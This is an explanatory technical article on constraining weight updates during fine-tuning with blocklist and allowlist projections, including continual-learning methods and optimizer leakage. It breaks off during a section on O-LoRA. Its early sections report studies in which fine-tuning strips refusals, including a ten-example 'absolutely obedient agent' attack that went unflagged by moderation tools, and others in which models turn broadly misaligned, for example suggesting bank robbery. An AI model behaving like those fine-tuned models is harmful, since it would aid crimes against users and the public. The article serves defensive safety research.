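# Blocklist and Allowlist Constraints on Weight Updates During Fine-Tuning

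## Fine-tuning, its side effects and the two kinds of constraint

Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished neural network on a smaller set of examples to make it better at a particular job. A company might fine-tune a general language model on its customer letters, or a hospital might use clinical notes. This costs far less than training a model from scratch, and it usually works. It can also change behaviour unrelated to the examples. For example, a model that used to refuse to help with crimes may start helping. One family of remedies restricts which way the model's internal numbers may move during training. A blocklist removes movements known to do harm and permits all others, while an allowlist permits only movements judged safe.

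### Weights, gradients and updates

A language model is a long calculation that turns a piece of text into a probability for each word that might come next. The calculation contains billions of adjustable numbers, the weights, most of which sit in large rectangular tables (matrices). Training needs a measure of error, the loss. For language models this is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the wanted answer, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a great deal. The gradient is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry records how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone increased slightly. Training moves every weight a little way against its entry:

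$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the set of all weights at step $t$, $L$ is the loss, $\nabla L$ is its gradient, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Fine-tuning repeats this step many times on different examples. An update is the change in the weights from one step or from the whole run, and $\Delta\theta$ is the total update.

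An update has one number for every weight, so it is a vector in a space with as many dimensions as there are weights. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern of change across the weights, such as raising one weight by two units for every unit another is lowered and leaving the rest unchanged. An update has a part along any direction, just as a walk north-east has a northward part and an eastward part. A subspace consists of all the combinations of a chosen set of directions.

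Full fine-tuning changes every weight. Many practitioners use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead, which leaves each original matrix $W$ alone and learns two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product it adds on top:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

The rank $r$ is the shorter dimension of the thin matrices, and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million entries. With $r = 16$, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of that. The update to the matrix is a sum of at most 16 simple patterns, each the product of one column of $B$ and one row of $A$. LoRA doesn't restrict which patterns training can produce, so by itself it is neither a blocklist nor an allowlist. Several of the experiments below used LoRA and still found damage.

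### Forgetting

The oldest known side effect of fine-tuning is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses the ability to do an earlier task as it learns a new one. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and N. J. Cohen trained a small network on 17 single-digit sums that involve adding one until it answered all of them correctly, then began training it on the sums that involve adding two. After a single round of the new sums, it could no longer answer the old ones properly. This also happens in large language models. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) describes how specialising a model on narrow data often degrades its broader abilities. The obvious remedy is to mix the old training data back in, but outsiders can rarely do so because developers keep most of that data private.

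Forgetting happens because the loss on a new task B contains no information about an old task A. For a small step, the old loss changes by roughly

$$-\eta \, \nabla L_A \cdot \nabla L_B$$

where the dot stands for multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding up. If the gradients broadly agree, the sum is positive and the old task improves as well. If they oppose each other, the old task gets worse, and if they stand at right angles, it hardly changes. The damage therefore depends on the direction of the update as well as its length, which is the basic reason to think that limiting directions could help.

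Sources disagree about how permanent the damage is. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the old knowledge as destroyed and unrecoverable without retraining. That is probably too strong as a general rule, since *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) proposes a way to recover damaged capabilities without retraining.

### Lost refusals

Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, but further fine-tuning can weaken this training even when nobody intends it to. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 grade the replies from 1 to 5. After one pass through Alpaca, the share of replies with the worst grade rose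 from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama.

Deliberate attacks did far more damage with far less data. Fine-tuning on ten openly harmful examples, at a cost of under 20 US cents, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. Another ten examples contained no toxic language but taught the model that it was an "absolutely obedient agent", which raised the rate from 0% to 87.3%. None of the moderation tools tested flagged this second set, so screening the data is not a sufficient defence. A real training set may also contain both harmless and harmful examples. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) uses such a mixture, with 80% mathematics problems and 20% harmful material.

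Newer models have the same weakness. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first trained a copy of a model on harmful answers and used the resulting change in weights as a "danger direction". They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open Chinese model, on 5,000 examples from a benign dataset and measured at every step how far the accumulated update had moved along that direction. This distance grew as the safety score of the model's replies fell from about 5 to below 1. Most of the drift came early, when the score fell by only about one point; most of the fall came later, after the drift had slowed. The team also deliberately moved the original model's weights along the danger direction, and its safety fell, which suggests that movement along this direction does cause harm but doesn't rule out other causes.

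Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken the safeguards of models that process audio. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on selected harmless audio raised the success rate of attempts to bypass these safeguards from single digits to as much as 87%.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also produce bad behaviour that is broader than anything in the training data. Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and discovered that it then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They named the effect emergent misalignment. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives an example in which a user asks for ten ways to get money quickly. The ordinary GPT-4o suggests freelance work and selling valuables, while a copy trained on wrong advice about car maintenance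 begins its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), the full study behind that example, covered eight fields of advice, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each field, the team generated 6,000 questions with three sets of answers: correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong. Fine-tuning on either kind of wrong answer made the model broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on the correct answers did not, so the cause was the content of the answers rather than fine-tuning on the subject itself. Subtly wrong answers, which are harder to spot when reading the data, did slightly more damage than obviously wrong ones.

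This misalignment can occur without any loss of refusals. The OpenAI team tested a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuning on wrong advice misaligned it about as much as the normal version. Forgetting may still play some part. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues treat the forgetting of earlier alignment training as a partial explanation in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2026), and note that benign data can also cause the effect, though much more weakly.

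How often emergent misalignment appears depends heavily on the model. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), three models trained on medical, financial and sports data gave misaligned answers to between 27% and 35% of prompts from outside those subjects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) compared eight open models across thirteen training sets, on a scale from 0 (no change from the original model) to 1 (the worst possible outcome). Ministral-3-14B scored 0.565, Llama-3.3-70B 0.306 and Qwen3.8-27B only 0.001, with no clear relation to size. Ministral also lost almost seven percentage points of general capability, which may have inflated its score. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual architecture, and LoRA changed the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers, so its score may be low simply because the training had less effect on it.

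Domingues and colleagues also found that the eight questions that most studies use to test for misalignment can miss the damage. Fine-tuning on one set of wrong mathematics answers produced no misaligned replies to those questions, but it raised deception on the broader benchmark by 0.31 on the same scale.

### Permission and exclusion

Some remedies do not restrict the direction of the update. One is to add examples of refusals to the training data. When Qi and colleagues mixed 1,000 of them into Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of worst-grade replies after fine-tuning was 22.1% instead of 31.8%, still four times the rate before fine-tuning. Another is to penalise the model for every departure from its original behaviour. Kaczér and colleagues point out that this penalty applies regardless of the kind of change, so it may obstruct a harmless task that requires new behaviour. Blocklists and allowlists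 are meant to be more selective about which changes they restrict.

Suppose an update has three perpendicular components: three units along a direction known to weaken refusals, two along a direction that tests have found harmless, and five along a direction that nobody has examined. A blocklist removes the first component and keeps the other two, while an allowlist keeps only the second. Both operations are projections, which keep the part of an update in a chosen subspace and drop the rest. The constraints differ only in how they treat the unexamined component, which a blocklist permits and an allowlist forbids.

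That difference between the two constraints matters most because there are so many unexamined directions. The matrix with 4,096 rows has 16.8 million independent directions, and a large model has hundreds of such matrices. Nobody will test more than a tiny fraction of them. The constraint's default therefore applies to nearly all of the space, though one has to measure how much of a given update falls there.

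The choice between blocklists and allowlists also arises in computer security. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles. The second, which they credited to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965, is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." First, they argued, the designers of a large system will fail to think properly about some objects, and it is safer if those objects are inaccessible by default. Second, a mistake in a permission list tends to block access that should be allowed, which people soon notice, whereas a mistake in an exclusion list tends to allow access that should be blocked, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

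Both reasons apply fairly well to weight updates. If an allowlist leaves out a direction that the task needs, the model learns the task badly and the developer can see this in the scores. But the scores may look excellent even when a blocklist has left out a harmful direction. The analogy is weaker in another respect, because a file is a separate object with a name and a request for it is easy to recognise, whereas directions in weight space blend into one another. Two changes that are harmless alone may also do harm together, since the model's output is not a simple sum of its weights.

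Blocking by default is also not always safe. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules. Massacci, in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security*, argues that denying access may no longer be a sufficient default once computers run cars and aircraft, where blocking an action can be dangerous. Similarly, an allowlist in fine-tuning might block an update that would repair a model's safety.

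The choice between the two constraints therefore depends partly on tests of capability loss, coverage and evasion. Capability loss is the drop in task performance that results when the constraint removes part of a model's update. Coverage is the share of possible failures that the constraint prevents, including failures nobody thought to list. Evasion occurs when training produces the unwanted behaviour anyway, by a route the constraint leaves open.

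## Blocklists and allowlists written as projections

Blocklists and allowlists take only a few lines of algebra. The harder part is deciding how strictly to apply the constraint and at what stage of training, because common optimizers can undo a projection that was exact when applied.

### The projector

Write the update as a vector $g$ with $d$ entries, and suppose there are $k$ listed directions. If two of them overlap, subtracting the part of $g$ along each in turn removes the shared portion twice. The usual cure is to replace them with an orthonormal basis, which is a set of perpendicular directions of length one that covers the same subspace. Place these basis vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix $U$. The projector is then

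$$P = UU^\top$$

Multiplying $g$ by $U^\top$ gives $k$ numbers, each measuring how far $g$ extends along one basis vector. Multiplying those numbers by $U$ adds up the basis vectors in the same amounts. The result, $Pg$, is the point of the subspace closest to $g$, and the remainder $g - Pg$ is perpendicular to it. With $I$ for the identity matrix, which changes nothing, the two constraints are

$$\text{blocklist: } g \mapsto (I - P)g \qquad\qquad \text{allowlist: } g \mapsto Pg$$

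where $U$ holds the harmful directions for a blocklist and the trusted ones for an allowlist. Software stores only $U$. The full $P$ for a matrix of 16.8 million weights would have about 280 trillion entries.

For example, an update might be $(2, 3, 1)$, where tests have found the first axis harmful and the second safe, and nobody has examined the third. The blocklist removes the harmful component, leaving $(0, 3, 1)$, and the allowlist keeps only the safe one, leaving $(0, 3, 0)$. An update's energy is its squared length, here $4 + 9 + 1 = 14$. Each projection splits the update into perpendicular kept and removed parts, so their energies add up to the total. The blocklist keeps 10/14 (71%) of the energy and the allowlist keeps 9/14 (64%). The difference of 1/14 is the unexamined component's share.

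Projection is also the best step available under the constraint, in a precise sense. Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Muon-OGD*, derive it from a small optimization problem. Among all steps $\Delta$ with no part along the blocked directions, they look for the one that minimises

$$\langle G, \Delta \rangle + \frac{L}{2}\lVert \Delta \rVert^2$$

where $G$ is the gradient and $L$ a constant. The first term rewards moving downhill and the second charges for distance. The answer is the ordinary gradient step with its blocked part removed.

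### Either form can describe any subspace

The matrix $I - P$ is itself a projector. If $V$ is an orthonormal basis for everything perpendicular to $U$, then $UU^\top + VV^\top = I$, and so

$$(I - UU^\top)g = VV^\top g$$

Blocking the first axis of a three-dimensional space is the same operation as allowing only the second and third. Any subspace constraint can therefore be written as a blocklist or an allowlist, and the resulting projection matrix doesn't show which one the designer intended. However, the designer of a blocklist has measured the subspace to remove and allows the unexamined directions, while the designer of an allowlist has measured the subspace to keep and blocks them.

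Orthogonal gradient descent and related methods are blocklists, because they use the gradients or inputs of old tasks to decide which weight changes to block and allow all other changes. The usual descriptions can obscure this. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven, 2023), for example, describes these methods as confining each new task to "previously unused subspaces", which sounds like an allowlist. *Training Networks in Null Space of Feature Covariance for Continual Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) also uses a blocklist. It trains in a null space, the set of weight changes that leave a layer's output on given inputs unchanged, and takes those inputs from old tasks. A change that has no effect on the old inputs may still do harm on others.

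Both forms also depend on accurate estimates of the listed directions. If the true harmful direction lies 30 degrees away from the one on the blocklist, the projection lets through $\sin^2 30° = 25\%$ of the energy of movement along the true direction. An allowlist whose trusted direction tilts 30 degrees towards a harmful one lets through the same share.

### How much of an update survives

A random update has no preferred direction, so on average each of $d$ perpendicular directions carries $1/d$ of its energy (squared length). With 20 listed directions out of 4,096, a blocklist removes about 0.5% of the energy, and an allowlist keeps only that 0.5%. The part an allowlist keeps is about 7% as long as the original update.

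The proportions can be more extreme when the update is a matrix. Multiplying it by a projector on one side treats every column separately, so 20 directions out of 4,096 still account for 0.5% of a random update's energy. Lu and colleagues instead use a two-sided rule, $U^\top \Delta V = 0$, which blocks only combinations of a listed output pattern with a listed input pattern. Listing 20 of each blocks 400 of the 16.8 million directions in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, or 0.0024% of the energy.

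Real updates are far from random. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018) reports that the gradient soon lies mostly within a small subspace where the loss curves most sharply. A blocklist of 20 directions that covered this subspace could therefore remove most of a gradient, and an allowlist of the same directions could keep most of it.

However, the amount of energy a projection keeps is a poor guide to how much the model still learns. The 2018 paper suggested that descent using only the steep subspace would reduce the loss about as well as ordinary descent. In *BSFA* (2025), projecting every update onto that subspace stopped the training loss from falling further, while projecting onto the low-curvature remainder still reduced it. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) reports the same pattern when several machines train copies of a model separately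 and periodically average the results. Applying only the steep part of the averaged change made the loss stall or diverge.

This can happen in a narrow valley, such as the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(100x^2 + y^2)$. At the point $(1, 1)$, the gradient is $(100, 1)$, so the steep direction $x$ has 99.99% of the energy. With a learning rate of 0.02, each step flips the sign of $x$ without changing its size, while $y$ shrinks by 2%. An allowlist that kept only $x$ would therefore keep almost all of the energy but never reduce the loss.

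### Hard, soft and conditional constraints

The projections above are hard constraints, since none of the blocked component gets through. A strength $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 gives a weaker version:

$$g \mapsto g - \alpha UU^\top g$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the blocklist turns $(2, 3, 1)$ into $(1, 3, 1)$. This halves the harmful component and leaves a quarter of its energy. Over enough steps, the weights can still move any distance in the harmful direction.

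A soft penalty works through the loss instead. With $\theta_0$ for the original weights, a soft blocklist adds the term

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert U^\top(\theta - \theta_0)\rVert^2$$

and a soft allowlist penalises the part of $\theta - \theta_0$ outside the trusted subspace. The resistance grows with distance. If the task pulls the weights along a blocked direction with a constant force of 2 and $\lambda = 4$, they settle where the forces balance, at a distance of 0.5. A hard projection would hold them at zero. The penalty lets the task buy some forbidden movement if the benefit is large enough, which helps if the list is wrong and hurts if it is right.

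In *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a small comparison of a soft and a hard constraint, and neither was clearly better. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open language model, on news classification, then sentiment, then data extraction. CLoRA, the soft method, penalises LoRA's matrices in relation to a fixed subspace. OPLoRA, the hard one, projects updates away from selected patterns in the original weights. Average final accuracy was 80.5% with CLoRA, 81.3% with OPLoRA and 77.3% without protection. With CLoRA, sentiment accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 91.4%, but news accuracy fell from 82.8% to 50.0%. With OPLoRA, news accuracy fell less, from 85.9% to 74.2%, but sentiment accuracy fell more, from 93.0% to 70.3%. Each method had only two runs, so the ranking could easily change. The model trained with OPLoRA forgot even though the constraint held almost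 perfectly, with at most about two parts in 100 trillion of the updates' energy in the protected subspace. That subspace came from the original weights, which predated the tasks the model forgot.

The half-space rule projects only when two gradients conflict. Let $g$ be the gradient of the new task and $g_{\text{old}}$ the gradient on stored examples of old behaviour. If $g \cdot g_{\text{old}} \geq 0$, the step should help the old behaviour or leave it alone, and the rule changes nothing. Otherwise it replaces $g$ with

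$$g - \frac{g \cdot g_{\text{old}}}{g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{old}}}\, g_{\text{old}}$$

Suppose $g_{\text{old}} = (1, 0, 0)$. The gradient $(2, 3, 1)$ is unchanged, while $(-2, 3, 1)$ becomes $(0, 3, 1)$. An ordinary blocklist would remove the first component from both, losing the first gradient's improvement to the old behaviour. The permitted steps form a half-space whose boundary passes through the origin. A half-space can contain a step without containing its reverse, so it is not a subspace, and the rule cannot be rewritten as a subspace allowlist. The rule still works like a blocklist, since it permits every step that does not oppose a measured gradient.

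The best-known versions of conditional projection are GEM (Gradient Episodic Memory), which sets a separate boundary for each old task, and A-GEM, which uses one averaged gradient. Hess and colleagues added each to replay, in which training continues on stored old examples. A-GEM made no significant difference, and in one setting its conflict test never triggered. GEM raised final accuracy from 91.9% to 93.7% on rotated handwritten digits but lowered it from 48.6% to 23.9% on a set of natural images.

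The rule can also act on the weights themselves. In *SPARD*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) take an ordinary step to new weights $\theta^+$ and then measure the loss on a set of safe examples. If this exceeds a threshold $\tau$, such as the original model's average loss on those examples, they correct the weights:

$$\theta = \theta^+ - \frac{L_{\text{safe}}(\theta^+) - \tau}{\lVert g_{\text{safe}} \rVert^2}\, g_{\text{safe}}$$

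Here $g_{\text{safe}}$ is the gradient of the safety loss, and a cap limits the size of the correction. If the loss is 0.5, the threshold is 0.4 and the squared length of the gradient is 4, the multiplier is 0.025, which by a linear estimate lowers the loss by 0.1. GEM only prevents steps that would increase the loss, whereas this correction can also reduce a loss that is already too high.

The correction depends on which safe examples are used to compute the gradient. After the team fine-tuned on mathematics problems mixed with 10% harmful data, attacks succeeded 68.8% of the time when the safe examples had little in common with the training data and 11.4% of the time when they were moderately to highly similar to it. The rate rose to 16.6% with nearly identical examples, probably because such a set covers too few kinds of harm.

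Freezing weights is the crudest variant. A frozen weight is a blocked direction that lies along one coordinate axis, and $P$ is zero except for some ones on its diagonal. Training only the last layer is an allowlist of that layer's axes. Hess and colleagues discuss the extreme case, in which each task gets a separate part of the network. This prevents forgetting entirely but also prevents one task from improving another. Freezing works poorly when the harmful direction spreads over many weights. For example, blocking the direction $(3, 1)$ completely would require freezing both weights, which would also block the harmless perpendicular direction.

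### Gradients, steps and total changes

A developer can project each gradient before the optimizer uses it, each step after the optimizer produces it, or the total change after training. Under plain gradient descent, a step is the gradient times a constant, so projecting either one gives the same update. If the subspace stays fixed, the total change also satisfies the constraint, because it is a sum of permitted steps.

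Projecting only at the end of training gives a different model than projecting at every step. Suppose a task needs two weights, both starting at zero, to add up to 2. Unconstrained training raises them equally and arrives at $(1, 1)$. Blocking the first weight afterwards leaves $(0, 1)$, which loses half of what the model learned. If the projection applies at every step, only the second weight moves, reaching $(0, 2)$, which solves the task. Projecting during training lets the model find a permitted solution if there is one, even when the training data is harmful.

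Projection after training still has practical advantages. It is a single operation that takes little compute, it works on a model that somebody else has fine-tuned, and it lets the developer try several strengths without retraining. Safe LoRA, for example, projects the LoRA weights of selected layers into a safety-aligned subspace. A one-sided projection also preserves the LoRA format, since $(I - P)BA = [(I - P)B]A$ and only $B$ has to change. Projecting the gradients of $A$ and $B$ separately does not necessarily impose the intended constraint on their product, which is what the model uses.

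### Why projecting the gradient can fail with Adam

Adam, a standard optimizer for language models, does not step straight along the gradient. For each weight it keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and another, $v$, of the squared gradient, and it takes the step

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\, \frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \epsilon}$$

The hats mark a correction for starting both averages at zero, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Every weight has its own divisor, so Adam changes the direction of the step as well as its length.

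Suppose an allowlist permits only the line through $(3, 1)$, and the raw gradient is $(4, -2)$. Projecting the gradient onto that line gives $(3, 1)$. Adam's first step divides each entry by its own size, which gives $(1, 1)$, ignoring the learning rate and the minus sign. The part of $(1, 1)$ on the permitted line is $(1.2, 0.4)$, and the remainder is $(-0.2, 0.6)$. Their energies are 1.6 and 0.4, so 20% of the step's energy lies in the forbidden direction, even though the projected gradient had none there.

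The leak occurs because Adam's steps depend on the choice of coordinates, as *LDAdam* (2024) points out. If the permitted line were an axis, nothing would leak. This is why freezing is safe: a frozen weight's gradient is zero and stays zero after scaling. *Model Compression with Exact Budget Constraints via Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) gives a bound on the leak that is proportional to how unevenly Adam scales the weights, so equal scaling brings the leak to zero. *Subspace Networks* (2025) applies this by giving all the weights in a row of a matrix the same scale, which keeps a row inside the permitted subspace if it starts there. AdamW, a common variant of Adam, also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and projecting the gradient does not affect this shrinkage.

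Adam can also cancel a partial projection. Halving every gradient along a protected direction ($\alpha = 0.5$) halves both $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$, so their ratio ends up roughly unchanged. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning*, predict that the effective learning rate along the direction grows by a factor of $1/(1 - \alpha)$. They measured 2.14 at $\alpha = 0.5$, where the formula gives 2, and 5.38 at $\alpha = 0.8$, where it gives 5. The formula is exact only if the protected direction coincides with a single weight.

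Their remedy feeds the projected gradient into $m$ and the raw gradient into $v$. On a sequence of eight text domains, this lowered their forgetting score to 9.1, compared with 11.0 when both averages used the projected gradient and 12.6 with no protection. But when successive domains overlapped heavily, the remedy at fixed strength scored 14.1, worse than the 13.2 of unprotected training. The score improved to 9.4 only when the strength fell automatically as the overlap grew. The remedy also doesn't stop the leak. In the example above, it gives the step $(0.75, 0.5)$, which still has 7% of its energy in the forbidden direction.

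Soft penalties have a related problem. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) notes that a penalty passed through Adam mixes with the task gradient in both of Adam's running averages, so its effective strength can vary across weights and over time. The paper's optimizer applies the penalty as a separate step.

The direct fix for the leak is to project the step after Adam computes it, as *Visual Prompt Tuning in Null Space for Continual Learning* (2024) does. This guarantees that the step is permitted, but not that it reduces the task loss. For example, with the same permitted line and a raw gradient of $(1, -4)$, Adam's first step subtracts a multiple of $(1, -1)$, which projects to $(0.6, 0.2)$. The raw gradient projects to $(-0.3, -0.1)$, which points the opposite way, so subtracting the projected step increases the task loss.

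One can avoid this by defining "perpendicular" to match the optimizer. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning*, a method for removing selected knowledge from a model, use

$$P^{(H)} = U(U^\top H U)^{-1}U^\top H$$

where, for Adam, $H$ is a diagonal matrix containing the inverse of each weight's scale. Both the update and the blocked gradients are rescaled before the projection. In the last example this gives about $(-0.23, -0.08)$, which lies on the permitted line and points the right way. Garg, Kolhe and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, choose a different measure, the Fisher information, which weighs a change by its effect on the model's output probabilities.

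Muon, a newer optimizer for weight matrices, breaks each update into perpendicular patterns and gives them all equal strength, which can bring back a direction that was removed from the gradient. Lu and colleagues show that the best Muon step under a blocklist has no closed-form solution. They approximate it by repeatedly adding multiples of the blocked directions to the gradient until the final step has almost no component along them. They find that one or two rounds per step are enough in practice.

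A constraint that holds exactly at every step may still preserve very little. Ma and colleagues trained Mistral-7B to label sentiment with codes, applying the half-space rule either before or after Adam. They recalculated the old gradient from 48 stored examples at every step. With one averaged gradient, projection before Adam preserved 97.8% of the old answers, while projection after Adam preserved only 7.1%, hardly better than the 5.4% without protection. Accuracy on the new task was similar, at 92.0% and 93.2% respectively. On 120 other questions that the model had originally answered correctly, projection before Adam preserved 54.6% of the answers and projection after Adam 3.7%. Separate constraints for four types of old question narrowed the gap on the first test, to 96.7% against 70.7%.

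The steps after Adam satisfied their constraint, but the constraint controls only the slope of the loss on the stored examples. Other old examples may have different gradients. The loss also curves, so a step can increase it even if the slope in that direction starts at zero. Over many steps, these increases can add up to a large loss.

That explains how projection after Adam can fail, but not why projection before Adam did so much better. One plausible reason is that projecting first keeps the conflicting component out of Adam's running averages, which changes every later step, though the experiment does not isolate this effect. The result also comes from a rule that blocks at most four directions at a time. An allowlist forbids nearly all directions, so Adam can leak the update into many more forbidden directions, which makes projecting only the gradient much riskier.

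## Protecting earlier tasks in continual learning

Continual learning is the study of networks that learn one task after another, usually without access to the earlier tasks' data. Safety researchers have adapted several of its blocklist methods.

### Orthogonal gradient descent

In *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019) considered a network that has finished task A, such as sorting images into ten classes, and is about to start task B. For an image $x$ and weights $w$, the network computes a score $f_j(x; w)$ for each class $j$ and chooses the class with the highest score. For each image in a sample from task A, the method stores the gradient of the correct class's score, which is the direction in weight space that changes the score fastest. The gradient of the loss would be less useful because it nearly vanishes on examples the network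 has already learned, even though changing the weights could still ruin its answers on them.

During task B, the method blocks these stored directions. With an orthonormal basis $U$ for them, every gradient $g$ becomes

$$\tilde g = (I - UU^\top)g$$

For a small step, the score on an old image changes to

$$f(x; w - \eta \tilde g) \approx f(x; w) - \eta\, \nabla f(x; w) \cdot \tilde g$$

The last term is zero for every stored gradient, so the old score stays the same to first order. The remaining error comes from curvature and shrinks with the square of the learning rate. The step still reduces the loss on task B if the learning rate is small enough and $\tilde g$ is nonzero, because then $g \cdot \tilde g = \lVert \tilde g \rVert^2 > 0$.

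This protection is approximate in practice. The team stored 200 gradients per task and computed them at the end of task A, so they become less accurate as the weights change.

In one of the original experiments, a small network learned to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST collection under five shufflings of the pixels, one after another. After all five, the network trained with the projection classified 79.5% of digits correctly under the first shuffling, compared with 60.6% after ordinary training. A-GEM, the half-space method with one averaged gradient, reached 85.5%, and a network trained on all the data together reached 93.2%. Protecting the first four tasks did not visibly lower accuracy on the fifth, which was 92.4% with or without the projection.

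Longer task sequences are harder. In *ONG*, Yadav, Mendoza and Korrapati (2025) used the same method to train a network on 15 shufflings, and accuracy on the first fell to 38.9%. A variant that also keeps some old examples and recomputes their gradients after each task kept that accuracy at 74.7%, so outdated gradients probably explain much of the loss.

The same team tried rescaling each gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information before projecting it. Average forgetting rose from 4.2 to 58.7 percentage points, probably because the projection made each step perpendicular to the rescaled gradients, but preserving the old scores requires a step perpendicular to the original gradients.

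The other difficulty is memory, because each stored gradient has one entry per weight. The original MNIST network had about 90,000 weights, so 200 gradients contained about 18 million numbers. For a model with 7 billion weights, 200 gradients would contain 1.4 trillion numbers, or about 2.8 terabytes at two bytes each, and every new task would add the same amount.

### Protecting the inputs of each layer

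Gradient projection memory (GPM), which Saha, Garg and Roy (2021) introduced in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, needs far less storage because it records layer inputs instead of gradients. A linear layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. The gradient of the loss on one example is

$$\nabla_W L = \delta x^\top$$

where $\delta$ lists how fast the loss changes with each of the layer's outputs. Every row of this gradient is a multiple of $x$. The old task's gradients therefore all lie in the span of its inputs to the layer, meaning all the combinations of those inputs.

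Now suppose that training on a new task changes the weights by $\Delta W$. The layer's output on an old input becomes

$$(W + \Delta W)x = Wx + \Delta W x$$

If $\Delta W x = 0$, the output is exactly what it was before. To ensure this, let the columns of $M$ be an orthonormal basis for the old inputs, and replace each new gradient $G$ with $G(I - MM^\top)$. Since $x$ lies in the span of $M$, $MM^\top x = x$, and so

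$$G(I - MM^\top)x = G(x - x) = 0$$

The sum of many such steps has the same property. For example, if the old input is $(1, 2)$, a row of $\Delta W$ equal to $(2, -1)$ contributes $2 - 2 = 0$. On a new input $(3, 1)$ it contributes 5, so the layer can still learn.

This result holds for steps of any size, unlike the first-order argument for orthogonal gradient descent. It also extends through the network, because if the first layer's outputs stay the same, the second layer receives the same inputs as before, and so on.

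Real inputs usually have some energy in every direction, so protecting them exactly would block every update. GPM therefore uses the singular value decomposition to rank perpendicular directions by how much of the inputs' energy they contain, and keeps enough of the top-ranked ones to cover a chosen share, such as 95% or 99%. A higher share reduces forgetting but leaves less room for new tasks. After each new task, GPM adds only the directions that its memory does not already cover.

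On ten shuffled versions of MNIST, GPM reached an average accuracy of 93.9%, against 82.6% for orthogonal gradient descent, with about 1/400 of the memory. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, GPM stores at most 4,096 vectors of that length, which is the size of a square weight matrix. This is still a lot to compute and store across a large language model. *Beyond Retention* (2026) considers it infeasible and estimates the protected subspace within the much smaller set of LoRA weights.

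*Towards Guarantees for Parameter Isolation in Continual Learning* (Lanzillotta, Singh and colleagues, 2023) compared orthogonal gradient descent and GPM at different learning rates on five sets of rotated digits. At a rate of 0.00001, both methods caused little forgetting. At 0.01, orthogonal gradient descent caused about as much forgetting as ordinary training, while GPM still caused little. Ordinary training moved the weights an average distance of 1.2 from the old solutions at the low rate and 8.2 at the high one. Orthogonal gradient descent relies on gradients measured at the old solutions, so it protects earlier tasks less well when the weights move this far.

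*Learning in the Null Space* (Pham, Vepakomma and Horváth, 2026) introduces NESS, a method that builds the constraint into the weights by writing the update as a product of two matrices. One is a fixed basis of directions in which old inputs have little energy, and training changes only the other. No optimizer can move the update out of this subspace, so the leak that Adam causes in projected gradients cannot occur. NESS trains only a fixed set of directions, but it is still a blocklist, like other null-space methods.

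### A separate adapter for each task

O-LoRA uses the LoRA weights from earlier tasks as a cheap substitute for stored gradients or inputs. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), who proposed it in *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning*, train a new LoRA adapter for each task and freeze the earlier ones. Let $A_i$ be the thin matrix whose columns span the subspace of task $i$'s adapter. While training task $t$, they add a penalty to the loss:

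$$\lambda \sum_{i<t} \lVert A_i^\top A_t \rVert^2$$

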